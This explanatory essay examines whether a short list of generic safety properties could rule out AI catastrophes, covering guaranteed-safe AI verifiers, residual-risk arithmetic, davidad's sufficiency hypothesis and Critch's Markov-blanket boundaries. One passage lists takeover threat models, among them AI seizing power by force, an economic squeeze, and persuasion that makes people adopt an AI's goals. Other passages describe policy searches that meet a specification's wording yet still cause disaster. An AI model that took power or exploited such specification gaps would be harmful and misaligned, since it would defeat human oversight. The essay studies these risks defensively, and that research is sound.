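# Can a Few Generic Safety Properties Rule Out AI Catastrophes?

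## Safety specifications and what it means to cover catastrophes

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical proof that their effects on the world will stay within bounds people wrote down beforehand, or a proven limit on the probability that they will not. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the family in a 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it as a research direction worth pursuing, under the name "guaranteed safety by design."

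Even with such a guarantee, a system could respect every bound and still cause a disaster that nobody had thought to rule out. It therefore matters what people need to write down, and in particular whether a short list of properties that don't mention any particular task could rule out every catastrophe.

### World model, specification, verifier

In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a 2024 Cognitive Revolution interview with Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, two of the paper's co-authors, host Nathan Labenz works through the example of a self-driving car. A neural network takes in camera images and a destination and outputs commands to steer, brake or accelerate. It usually drives well, but nobody can tell by inspecting its internals what it will do on a road unlike any in its training data. The proposal leaves the network unchanged and places three components between it and the car's controls.

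One is a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world. For the car, this could be Newtonian mechanics applied to the positions and momenta of nearby objects. Another is the safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, such as that the car hits no pedestrian and never accelerates beyond a fixed limit. The last is the verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the specification holds in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. When the network outputs a command to accelerate and turn left, the verifier calculates what could follow in the model and lets the command through only if the chance of a violation is below a threshold. Otherwise the car slows down or pulls over. The bound has to cover every course of events the model allows, so running a few simulations would not be enough, because that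 is just more testing.

People have to choose the threshold separately from the specification. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that she would like the public to debate both which outcomes are unacceptable and how large a chance of them is tolerable.

Every guarantee of this kind depends on the world model. If the model leaves out ice, the car may slide through the junction despite a valid proof that it can stop within forty metres. Ammann's defence is that the assumptions are at least explicit, so a critic can point to the missing ice, whereas the assumptions behind a black box are just as numerous and much harder to find. She also wants the system to keep comparing its observations with the model's predictions after deployment, and to hand over to a more cautious backup when they diverge. That helps with ice, but less with a disaster that is over before anyone notices the divergence.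 World models with formal guarantees are also still hard to build, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Every model leaves something out, too. A model of a power grid may include the lines and generators but not the people who run them. Ammann would treat outside influences on the modelled part as uncertainty in the model, which would make the system more cautious.

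### Which catastrophes

The word "catastrophe" covers very different outcomes. The clearest case is extinction. Another is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose the power to decide their own future, for instance under a human or AI regime that nobody can ever remove. A third is a disaster from which a damaged civilisation recovers, such as a pandemic that kills a hundred million people.

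*Existential Risk* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents this definition alongside that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions exclude disasters from which humanity could recover, however many people they kill. A safety specification for a deployed system can hardly exclude such disasters, so it needs a wider definition of catastrophe that includes them.

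A list of properties may cover one of these outcomes and miss another. If a list guarantees only that people can always switch the system off, the system cannot rule over them forever, but it may release a pathogen before anyone reaches the switch. A guarantee that some minimum number of people survives would rule out extinction but permit nearly everything else. A claim that a list is sufficient must therefore specify which outcomes the list is meant to rule out. Dalrymple's sufficiency hypothesis, the conjecture that a set of properties humans can understand would make existential safety highly probable, is a claim about existential outcomes only.

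Permanent outcomes are also hard to specify because a trajectory, meaning one possible course of events in the world model, covers only a stated period, perhaps a day for a car and fifty years for something more ambitious. Fifty years of events can't show that a loss of control will last forever. A regime might hold for ten thousand years and then fall, and it would be odd to say that it had destroyed humanity's potential, though it would have wasted much of it. A specification aimed at permanent outcomes therefore needs a proxy that is observable within the period, such as whether people can still change course at the end of it. Such a proxy can miss a permanent loss of control or flag a temporary one.

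### Generic and deployment-specific properties

A generic property is one that can be stated without mentioning a particular task or domain. Two examples are "every effect of the system can be undone within a stated time" and "the system never uses more than a fixed amount of energy and computing power". Either could appear unchanged in the specification of a car, a trading program or a laboratory robot.

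A deployment-specific property applies to one use of a system and is stated in terms of that use. Two examples that would be meaningless for a car are that the controller of an electricity network keeps the frequency within half a hertz of 50 hertz, and that a machine that synthesises DNA makes no sequence matching an entry on a list of dangerous pathogens.

The practical work so far leans towards specifications for particular domains. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that the framework does not lend itself to a verifiably safe chatbot and should start in narrow domains such as power grids. Goldhaber agreed that chatbots were out of reach for now, but he pictured the method spreading gradually from infrastructure and software into messier areas as modelling gets easier. Generic properties are attractive because, if they worked, nobody would have to wait for the method to spread, and one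 list would cover even a system whose uses nobody can foresee.

### How much a specification contains

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each of the three components on a scale. Ammann explained in the interview that a higher level supports more confidence in the eventual guarantee but is usually harder to reach. The scale for specifications goes up to level 7, and three of its levels matter most to whether a short list of safety properties can rule out catastrophes.

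At level 3, a specification is a limited set of properties that people write by hand. The car's two rules are an example. They are not meant to be complete, since a car that hits no pedestrian and keeps its acceleration low could still drive into a river.

Level 6 keeps the hand-written properties but requires that together they rule out every serious harm, including the river and whatever else the drafters would have added had they thought of it. They need not describe a good outcome. At level 7 the specification encodes everything that humans might want, which is a far larger task. Labenz asked where the framework would put the answer to a trolley problem, in which a car must hit one group of people or another. Goldhaber put it in the safety specification. Some group of people would have to decide, perhaps in favour of saving the greater number, and write their answer down. A level 7 specification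 would contain an answer to every such question, and people have not agreed on the answers. Goldhaber was unsure whether the world model or the specification would be the bottleneck, and he said it was already tricky to represent harm formally, let alone everything humans value.

A short list of generic properties is therefore an attempt to reach level 6 without the work level 7 requires. But the wording of a specification doesn't show whether it is at level 6 or level 3. Both are lists that somebody wrote, and they differ in whether the list leaves out any catastrophe. Checking that requires examining the world as well as the list.

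### Coverage

Sets make the idea exact. Let Ω be the set of all trajectories in the world model over the stated period. Each property picks out the trajectories that satisfy it, and S is the set of those that satisfy every property on the list at once. Let C be the set of catastrophic trajectories and U the set of trajectories in which the system does something worth having. The list covers catastrophe completely when

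S ∩ C = ∅,

that is, when no trajectory satisfies all the properties and is catastrophic as well. Coverage, more loosely, is the extent to which satisfying the list keeps trajectories out of C.

Complete coverage alone is easy to get. A list that contradicts itself has an empty S and so covers every catastrophe. A list that keeps the machine switched off does too, provided that the machine is the only source of danger. The list must therefore also leave S ∩ U non-empty, and in practice S ∩ U must contain enough for somebody to want the system. Adding a property can shrink S but never enlarge it, so it never worsens coverage or makes the system more useful. A conservative property is sufficient for safety but also forbids some safe behaviour. "Never cross a double yellow line" is conservative because a driver should occasionally cross one to avoid a person in the road. How conservative the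 properties can be while leaving the system useful is a large question in itself.

The definition needs one correction, because some trajectories in Ω are catastrophic whatever the system does. An asteroid may strike, or a war may break out for unrelated reasons, and no property of an AI system can rule these out. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 thesis for the programme she directs at the British research agency ARIA, describes a form of specification that handles this by limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. If C is defined relative to that baseline, it contains only the catastrophes that depend on what the system does.

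The verifier can prove that a system's trajectories stay in S because S is formally defined. To prove that S and C do not overlap, it would need a formal definition of C too. If someone could define C exactly, the list of properties would be unnecessary, because the specification could be "not C". People want such lists because they can recognise catastrophes more easily than they can define them. The claim that a list covers catastrophe therefore rests on informal argument, even if the other steps are rigorously proved.

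### Residual risk

Few defenders of a list would insist that S ∩ C is strictly empty, and a probabilistic version asks for less. A catastrophe can happen in a world where the system has violated some property, or in a world where every property holds. The probability of the former is at most the probability of a violation, whence

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(some property is violated) + P(catastrophe and all properties hold).

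A verifier addresses the probability that the system violates a listed property. The other term on the right, the residual risk, is the probability that a catastrophe happens even though every listed property holds. Adding properties to the list cannot raise the residual risk and may lower it, but it also gives the system more properties to violate.

The numbers in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the two quantities combine over one year.

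| Proven bound on violation | Residual risk | Upper bound on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001000001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.000501 |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger, as in the middle row, lowers the upper bound in the top row by only about 0.1 per cent. Halving the residual risk and leaving the proof alone, as in the bottom row, nearly halves the bound. Even a perfect proof would barely improve on the middle row, because the residual risk is part of the probability of catastrophe, which therefore cannot fall below it. If each year carries the same independent risk, a residual risk of one in a thousand per year adds up to a chance of about 9.5 per cent over a century, while the proven bound on violations comes to about one in ten thousand.

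In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) found the same structure in scientific estimates of unlikely disasters, using the safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. If a report's estimate of catastrophe is one in a billion, that figure holds only if its argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flawed argument is not a harsh guess. They cite a statistical model on which between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

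Their argument applies to the proven bound as well as to the list. Ord and colleagues say a risk estimate can fail because of an inadequate theory, an inadequate model or a mistaken calculation. A machine-checked proof almost eliminates calculation mistakes. This is a real gain, since they think one error per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't make the world model more adequate. If we reuse their two figures of one in a thousand, now for the chance that the model is faulty and the chance of a violation when it is, the true probability of a violation in the top row would be about two in a million instead of one. If a faulty model led to a violation one time in ten, the probability would be about one in ten thousand. That is still only a tenth of the residual risk in the table, which would remain even if the model were perfect.

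The inequality does not settle how large the residual risk is, and the dispute over short lists is about its size. If it were one in a billion, the proof would matter most. AI systems are getting better at finding proofs, so the bound on violations should become easier to tighten, but no verifier estimates the risk from what the list has missed. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and her programme funds tools that help people audit them by bringing up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Auditing a list of safety properties means searching for members of S ∩ C, the courses of events in which every property holds and the result is still a catastrophe. A single plausible example shows that the list is incomplete. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the people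 searching may share the blind spots of the people who wrote it.

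## The claim that a short list is enough

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, made the claim in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. This was his draft plan for an AI system that would "ethically end the acute risk period", meaning the years in which one badly built AI could destroy humanity. People using AI tools would write a formal world model covering much of what scientists know about the Earth. They would negotiate a specification in the language of that model, and an AI would then search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that provably met it. davidad has since marked the draft as largely outdated by his later programme at ARIA, but discussion of the claim still starts from it.

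### The hypothesis and its premises

The plan depends on several hypotheses, and the one about the specification is called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. "Deontic" refers to what someone must, may or must not do, rather than to what is good. The hypothesis concerns features, which are functions that give every trajectory a score of zero or less. Zero means no violation, and a more negative score means a worse one. davidad conjectures that there is a set of features people can understand for which we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable whenever all the scores are near zero. He adds that technology within scientific reach could keep them there with high probability.

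Let S contain every trajectory on which all the features stay above −ε, where ε is a small tolerance, and let C contain the existential catastrophes. The hypothesis then asserts that, for a suitable policy,

P(C | S) ≤ δ and P(S) ≥ 1 − η,

with δ and η both small. It follows that the probability of catastrophe is at most δ + η. A verifier works on η, while δ is a ceiling on the residual risk. The world model in the draft is really a set of models, because often nobody can put a probability on which scientific theory is right, and the verifier's bound has to hold in every one of them.

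The hypothesis combines four premises, and they fail in different ways.

| Premise | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The world model can express the features | Drafters cannot write the specification |
| People can understand a set of features that would do the job | Reviewers cannot approve the specification |
| Existential safety is highly probable when the features hold | The system passes every check and a catastrophe happens anyway |
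| Available technology can satisfy the features | The search finds no policy that passes |

davidad expects that if any of his hypotheses is false, people will notice before deployment, and the attempt will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is reasonable when the search finds no policy or the drafters get stuck. It is much less reasonable when the features are simply not sufficient, since the proof then goes through as usual. His safeguard is a group of AI services that generate trajectories which satisfy the current specification but which people would strongly disapprove of. These services would find some gaps, but perhaps not all of them.

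A world model that lacks a concept can also cause unnoticed problems if the drafters substitute a similar concept that it has. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation that davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie say it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model must include. Features about bodies and toxins might need little beyond physics, chemistry and biology. A feature about who holds power needs a model of institutions, and drafters without one might write "nobody uses force" and hope that it is equivalent.

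The tolerance ε also requires that a score near zero mean little danger. Suppose a feature counts the people whose bodies the system has harmed. On the day the system infects one person with a new and contagious pathogen, the score is −1. A year later it may be −1,000,000,000. The feature reflects the danger only if the trajectory runs long enough to include the later harm.

To keep the features satisfiable, davidad adds in a footnote that only the system's own counterfactual effect on them would count during an initial period, while it builds infrastructure on a planetary scale. This is much like the do-nothing baseline in Ammann's thesis.

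The hypothesis doesn't require the list to be short or generic, only human-understandable, which is a weaker condition than either. The hope for a short, generic list comes from davidad's reasons for believing the hypothesis.

### Why a modest list might do

His main reason is that preventing harm requires specifying far less than everything people value. In the questions and answers beneath the draft, davidad says that success at the present stage does not require loading very much of human values into a system. The specification should conservatively imply that some of the most important bad things stay limited and that everyone keeps a minimum of good things, such as resources for at least their previous standard of living. A system could meet this specification without being able to judge whether a symphony is better than a football match, as long as it left the people who care about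 such questions alive and able to argue about them.

Prohibitions that limit only what the system itself does can never conflict, because doing nothing satisfies them all. Conflicts can arise once the list includes positive requirements, such as guaranteed resources or the task of ending the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie expect that the items would conflict most of the time and that the people involved would therefore have to strike a bargain. A bargain requires choosing weights, which brings back some of the questions about value that the prohibitions were supposed to avoid.

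davidad draws encouragement from the history of law. Societies have drawn increasingly formal lines around what counts as definitely bad, and he thinks those lines have done a great deal to reduce bad things overall. The comparison does support him on one point. A criminal code is much shorter than a theory of the good life, and people who disagree about the good life can live under the same code. But judges read the code with some common sense, legislatures amend it when somebody finds a loophole, and most citizens are not searching for loopholes in the first place. A powerful search for any policy that satisfies the text would meet it with much less of this around it, although the plan does give stakeholders a final review before deployment.

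Kolly and Segerie also cite an analogy from davidad. Someone with no deep understanding of music can be confident that a listener's hearing is safe as long as the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels. This limit works even for music that nobody has composed yet. It is also conservative, since it rules out some loud concerts that would do no lasting damage.

The cap works because music, however strange, can damage ears only by moving air, and sound pressure measures how hard the air moves. It doesn't protect against ear infections, which do damage in a different way. For the analogy to hold, existential catastrophes would also have to happen in only one way or a few ways, each involving something we can measure.

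davidad's own examples make that look demanding. In *AI Neorealism*, another post from December 2022, he lists people who use AI to take over the world permanently, AI systems that seize power by force, and an "economic squeeze" in which AI acquires nearly all the means of production through transactions that are innocent one by one. He also lists persuasion strong enough to make people adopt an AI's goals, and a spiral of pre-emptive strikes between militaries with AI. Weapons act on bodies, purchases act on ownership and messages act on beliefs, so a cap on one may leave the others untouched. davidad prefers not to enumerate failure modes at all, which is part of the attraction of a property that would exclude them together. His candidate is the preservation of boundaries, and whether it covers all these routes depends on what counts as a boundary and as crossing one.

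### Between full values and bare survival

davidad also argues from the distance between two extremes. One is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The other is the bare rule against killing everyone. davidad finds it quite plausible that some property Q lies strictly between them:

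all principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone.

He calls the distance a "vast moral gulf". He expects Q to be a natural abstraction, a concept that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. He bases this largely on Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant's work towards formalising boundaries.

Some intermediate property Q trivially exists. We can treat each rule as the set of trajectories that satisfy it. If n trajectories satisfy "don't kill everyone" but violate some principle of CEV, then adding some but not all of them to the CEV set gives an intermediate property. There are 2ⁿ − 2 such properties, or about a trillion when n = 40.

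Almost all of these candidate properties are useless because they are arbitrary collections of trajectories. Describing one takes about n bits, one for each trajectory to mark whether it is in the collection. There are fewer than 2ᵇ descriptions shorter than b bits, so only about one property in a million has a description that saves more than 20 bits. A wider gulf raises n, which multiplies the number of candidates but doesn't make the typical one simpler.

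davidad needs only one good Q, so this count does not refute him. It does mean that the size of the gulf is no reason to expect a simple one. Everything depends on his further claim that a natural abstraction happens to lie there, and that people can formalise it and a useful system can satisfy it.

The chain also ends in too weak a condition. Let Q be "at least a million people are alive at the end of the period". CEV would presumably endorse that, and it implies that not everyone is dead, so it lies in the gulf. It is simple, fairly easy to formalise and surely satisfiable. It also permits a regime that rules the million survivors for ever. The hypothesis promises existential safety, which by davidad's own account excludes a permanent takeover and the economic squeeze. A chain that supported it would have to read

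all principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ existential safety ⇒ don't kill everyone.

This leaves less room for Q, and the room that remains is more awkward. Whether somebody is alive is a fairly plain fact about a body, but whether humanity still directs its own future depends on which kinds of influence count, and whose. People who disagree about values may well disagree about that.

The start of the chain has a different fault. If everything that full human values would endorse must satisfy Q, then Q cannot be conservative, because a conservative property by definition forbids some good behaviour. Yet davidad says he wants a conservative property, and boundary preservation in its simplest form is one. In a later dialogue he points out that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting a patient who had consented. Kolly and Segerie quote him as saying that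 his plan could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from dying of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the body's boundary.

Safety doesn't require that part of the chain. Q only has to imply existential safety and leave the system useful. Q can therefore be stricter than what an ideal humanity would choose, and some of these stricter properties are very simple. The hard part is then finding a Q that leaves the system worth running, rather than finding a simple one.

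### Weeks or decades

In the draft, davidad suggested that the founding coalition might let the top-level policy run for "some number of decades". It would weigh the harm that some kinds of lock-in could do in that time against how long a more ambitious form of alignment might take to solve. Kolly and Segerie describe a much shorter period. They say davidad is optimistic about finding properties that ensure safety for a few weeks, until people discover a better solution, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. The sound cap has a similar limitation, since hearing damage depends on the length of exposure as well as the sound level.

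Residual risk accumulates over time. If it were one in 100,000 per week, for example, it would be about one in 25,000 over four weeks and about 1 per cent over twenty years.

The shorter period helps only if people replace the list with something better when the period ends. Kolly and Segerie describe a high-level policy that runs for perhaps a week, after which people can restart everything if they dislike the outcome. If they renewed the same list every week for twenty years, the total would again be about 1 per cent. Weekly renewal would give them about a thousand chances to repair the list, which would help a good deal against slow harms that they can recognise. It would not help against a catastrophe that is over within the week. It would help little against one that the system starts during the week but nobody can see until the following year, because limiting how long the system runs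 does not limit how long its effects last.

The claim is easier to believe if it covers only a short period, but it then fits less well with the system's purpose, which is to end the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie note that this means carrying out a process with significant influence on the world. A few weeks in which a system reshapes the world's infrastructure may carry more risk than many years of running an ordinary machine. In his answers beneath the draft, davidad calls the approach a compromise, or for optimists a contingency plan, and says that something like more ambitious value learning will be necessary in the long run.

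### Clean water, clean air and the remainder

In a February 2024 dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Chris Lakin, who was planning workshops on boundaries, suggested to davidad that protecting boundaries would not be sufficient for all of safety. Lakin thought people would probably also need to specify things that the boundaries do not obviously contain, such as clean water, clean air and "a tractably small set of other desiderata". davidad agreed.

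Suppose, for example, that a system diverts a river to cool its data centres. The people downstream have nothing to drink, even though the system has not touched anyone's body.

davidad was giving up less here than it may seem. Boundaries were his reason for optimism about the hypothesis, and he had not claimed that they were the whole list. In December 2022 he already described Q as presumably a conjunction of many properties, and he already wanted a minimum of resources for everyone. The dialogue does rule out the simplest version of the claim, on which one elegant concept would do all the work.

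By February 2024 the list had many parts. It included the boundaries around human beings, to some degree those around animals and plants, and perhaps those around nations and institutions. It also included water, air and other things that were not named. davidad said his ultimate goal for boundaries was to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation.

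Whether this is still short depends on what one counts. "Clean water" is two words, but a verifier would need limits on dozens of contaminants and a minimum quantity for every place where people live. Length does not much trouble davidad. He hopes that natural abstractions will make the best formal representations "shockingly compact", but he also points to Google's codebase, which has several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people. By that standard, a specification could be enormous and still be understandable to humans. But code review is much better at finding mistakes in what somebody has written than at finding requirements nobody thought of, which programmers often learn about from user complaints.

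Whether the drafters could know that the list is complete is a more useful test than its length. The physical conditions that keep a human body alive include water, air, food, a tolerable temperature and low radiation. Physiologists know these conditions fairly well, so the drafters could plausibly complete this part of the list. They might even derive it from one rule, for instance that the system must keep every environmental variable on which human survival depends within its historical range. The social conditions are harder to list. People may need an income, truthful news, courts that work and some say over the system itself, and no science has a complete list of these needs. "Tractably small" is a guess about how much remains, and neither Lakin nor davidad argues for it in the dialogue.

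The additions also make the list less generic. The concept of a boundary could apply to a cell, a person or a country, whereas clean water matters because humans drink it, and defining "clean" takes chemistry and medicine. Such an item is not deployment-specific, since the same clause could apply to a car factory and a power station, but writing it requires knowledge of the domain. A list with a dozen such items might be short enough to read in an afternoon, but whoever wrote it could no longer avoid going through the domains of human life and asking what could go wrong in each.

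### davidad's position since 2025

davidad's recent statements are mostly about the plan around the hypothesis. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview that he gave after leaving ARIA, he said that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 rested on a premise of international coordination. Everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would have to adopt his method for using AI safely, or an equivalent one. He no longer considers that politically feasible, though he still thinks the technical side could work.

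The approach he now describes as technically possible is narrower than a list for the whole planet. He thinks people could make a sound safety case for an application where they can reliably audit what a hazard is "in this context of use". The system would solve problems with a unique answer, leaving it no room to slip in anything else, and he guesses that such tasks generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. For a protective mask, he imagines something like fifty ranked design criteria, many of them tiebreakers that nobody really cares about. Those criteria have to single out one design, whereas a list against catastrophe only has to exclude harm, so the number needed for a mask doesn't show that the list must be long. Still, this approach requires drafters to write a new specification for every problem, which is the work a generic list was meant to avoid.

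davidad has also changed his mind about what AI systems learn. In 2022 he was looking for a natural abstraction partway between bare survival and full human values. He now thinks that machines have found one much closer to full human values. In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a January 2026 dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, he argues that somewhere between the capabilities of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, language models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping a natural abstraction of what it means to be good. In a companion dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says he finds it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

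If he is right, safety depends less on anyone writing down Q. But this does not support the sufficiency hypothesis, because a concept inside a neural network is not a formula that a verifier can check. Other people also have little evidence for judging the new view. davidad told The Cognitive Revolution that his evidence comes from probing one model after another for wisdom, and that he cannot transfer evidence of this kind. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* describes these recent writings as "quite strange and under-discussed", given that davidad previously had one of the most complete plans for addressing existential risk from AI.

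A small-scale test would be more informative than davidad's change of mind. Kolly and Segerie proposed a toy version of the planning framework in the style of a Super Mario game. Two years later, a reviewer commenting beneath *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* regretted that nobody seemed to have built one, and said the complete lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending such agendas to policymakers. Such a game would be far simpler than the Earth, but researchers could use it to test a short list. They could write down five properties, have a strong player look for disasters that satisfy all five, and see how many more properties they had to add before the player stopped finding any.

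davidad's view of what the list should exclude may have moved as well. In 2022 he counted it as an existential catastrophe if AI squeezed humanity out of decisions about resources and removed most human influence over the future. According to the notes that accompany the 2026 interview, he now regards the gradual disempowerment of biological humans as "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad. The same list could therefore be insufficient by his definition of 2022 and sufficient by the one he seems to hold now.

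## Boundary preservation

An AI system preserves boundaries if it affects people only through their ordinary senses, such as sight and hearing, and never acts directly on their bodies or brains. davidad put his hopes in this property because many different kinds of harm seem to violate it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), an online introduction to the mathematics, gives murder as an example of a physical boundary breach and mind control as an informational one. Its working hypothesis was that most active harm from AI, and possibly all of it, involves such a breach.

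### Markov blankets

The mathematics is based on conditional independence. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if someone who already knows Z learns nothing more about X from Y. For example, a windowless room gains and loses heat only through its walls. Anyone who knows the current temperatures of the room and its walls can predict the room's temperature a moment later, and a weather report would not improve the prediction, because the weather affects the room only through the walls. The walls are a Markov blanket, a set of variables that accounts for all the dependence between an inside and an outside.

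Andrew Critch extended the idea to living things in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He treats the world as a sequence of complete states, each depending only on the one before, and divides every state into four parts. The viscera, V, are the agent's inside. The active boundary, A, consists of the boundary features that the inside mostly controls, such as a person's speech and movements. The passive boundary, P, consists of the features that the surroundings mostly control, such as the light falling on the retina. Everything else is the environment, E.

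If the boundary is perfect, the environment can change the agent's inside and actions only through P, and the inside can change the agent's surroundings and perceptions only through A. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leakage with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits of uncertainty about X that learning Y removes, on average, for someone who already knows Z. His two measures are

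Infiltration = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Aggₜ I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

where Agg combines all the time steps into one number, for example by taking their average or their maximum. Infiltration is the influence of the environment on a person's next inner state and action, beyond what their present state and perceptions account for. Exfiltration is the trace that the inside leaves on the outside other than through action, as when someone reads a person's mind. The 2023 introduction counts only infiltration as a boundary violation and treats exfiltration as a matter of privacy.

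A living system in Critch's sense is separated from its surroundings, and its inside and boundary make decisions that keep the system going. A stone doesn't qualify because it does nothing to maintain its surface, whereas a bacterium works constantly to keep its membrane intact.

### A lamp, an eye and an implant

Suppose a machine sets a lamp (E) to red or green each minute by tossing a fair coin. A person's eye registers the colour one minute later (P). A minute after that, the person plans to turn left or right (V), and in the following minute they turn (A). By habit, they plan to turn left after seeing red and right after seeing green.

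Infiltration is zero here because the person's next plan depends only on what the eye has already registered, so the lamp's current colour adds no information about it. Yet the machine determines every turn the person takes. Influence through the senses never counts as infiltration, even when it is complete, which leaves a large gap for persuasion and deception.

Now add an implant. Each minute, with probability q, it bypasses the eye and sets the plan to match the lamp's current colour. Infiltration per minute is then

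h(q/2) − ½ h(q), where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x).

The term h(q/2) is the uncertainty about the next plan for someone who knows only what the eye registered. Half the time, the lamp's current colour differs from the colour the eye registered, so the implant changes the plan with probability q/2. The term ½ h(q) is the uncertainty that remains once that person also learns the current colour.

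| Chance that the implant acts | Infiltration, in bits per minute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1 |

Exfiltration is zero as long as the person's plans show only in their movements. If somebody removes the implant and adds a scanner that records each plan before the person turns, exfiltration rises to 1 bit per minute, assuming the machine keeps no log of old colours that would reveal the plan.

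### Bits and harm

The measure gives a sensible result in this example, but it tracks dependence, and terrible harm can involve very little dependence. Suppose the implant is replaced with a device that releases a lethal poison into the person's blood whenever the lamp is red. Infiltration in the first minute is 1 bit if red comes up half the time, and 0.08 bits if it comes up one time in a hundred. If the lamp is always red, the device is certain to poison anyone who has it, but infiltration is zero, a perfect score, because a colour that never varies carries no information.

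Drafters can fix this by asking what would have happened to the person if somebody had set the lamp to green. The score then measures cause and effect instead of correlation, which is surely closer to what Critch has in mind. But drafters must then choose which alternatives to compare, and a different choice can give a different score.

Drafters also have to choose Agg, the function that aggregates infiltration over time, which Critch leaves open. Suppose a machine tosses a coin on one known day in fifty years and kills a person if it lands heads. The maximum daily infiltration is 1 bit, but the daily average over the fifty years is about 0.00005 bits, which a careless drafter might accept as near zero. The maximum is safer here, but it would also penalise a stray magnetic field that shuffled a few harmless molecules in somebody's arm, since those molecules could easily carry more than one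 bit.

Infiltration can also be zero in a stabbing, because the knife meets the skin before it reaches an artery. If P includes the full physical state of a layer of skin thick enough that nothing crosses it in one time step, the stabbing affects the artery entirely through P. A commenter beneath *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* makes a similar point about computer security, where knowing that an attacker can get in only through the attack surface is little comfort. To count a stabbing as a violation, drafters could limit P to ordinary sensing, such as the pressure that nerves detect, and treat damaged tissue as a bypass. Or they could rely on Critch's further condition, since a dead person no longer makes decisions that maintain anything. Either way, they would need physiology to define normal functioning.

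### Finding the boundary

Before anyone can measure infiltration, the world model needs to represent where each person's boundary is. This is difficult because people walk about, eat and breathe. If the model's variables describe fixed regions of space, no fixed set of variables stays around a person who crosses a room. Commenters on the 2023 introduction disagree about how bad this is. One thinks a person's Markov blanket would either change radically with every movement or become very large and complicated. Another still considers Markov blankets the right building block, provided the variables can follow a moving thing, but admits to not having a full answer for how they would. The introduction suggests finding the boundaries through causal discovery, which uses data and experiments to work out which variables affect which. It gives little support for this working on real people. Its author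 recalls once asking a researcher in the field and getting an answer along the lines of "yeah possibly".

Scott Garrabrant, commenting on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, doubts that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive features, because both sides might control some features and neither might control others. In a handshake, two people jointly determine the position of each hand. Critch replied that drafters could assign each feature to the side with more control by using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides credit among joint contributors. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad calls the formalism's single global clock "clearly inadequate" and says he would rather order events by which can cause which.

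Researchers may well solve these technical problems, but better mathematics would not settle the cases below.

### Violence, pandemics and cancer

davidad expects protection from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, since a tumour starts on the inside of the blanket. For a list meant to exclude catastrophe this is a tolerable omission. Cancer kills millions of people every year, but it has never threatened to end civilisation.

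The pandemic example shows that the property is ambiguous. It might mean that the system itself never crosses a boundary, or that the system minimizes boundary crossings by anyone or anything. AI did not cause past pandemics, so a rule that restrained only the system would not have stopped them. davidad's examples therefore seem to require a system that actively protects people.

Imagine that a virus will infect ten million people unless the system vaccinates a million others against their will. A system that minimises the total number of crossings vaccinates them, because one million is less than ten million, whereas a system that must never cross a boundary lets the virus spread. Infiltration can be calculated for either policy, but the calculation doesn't show which is right.

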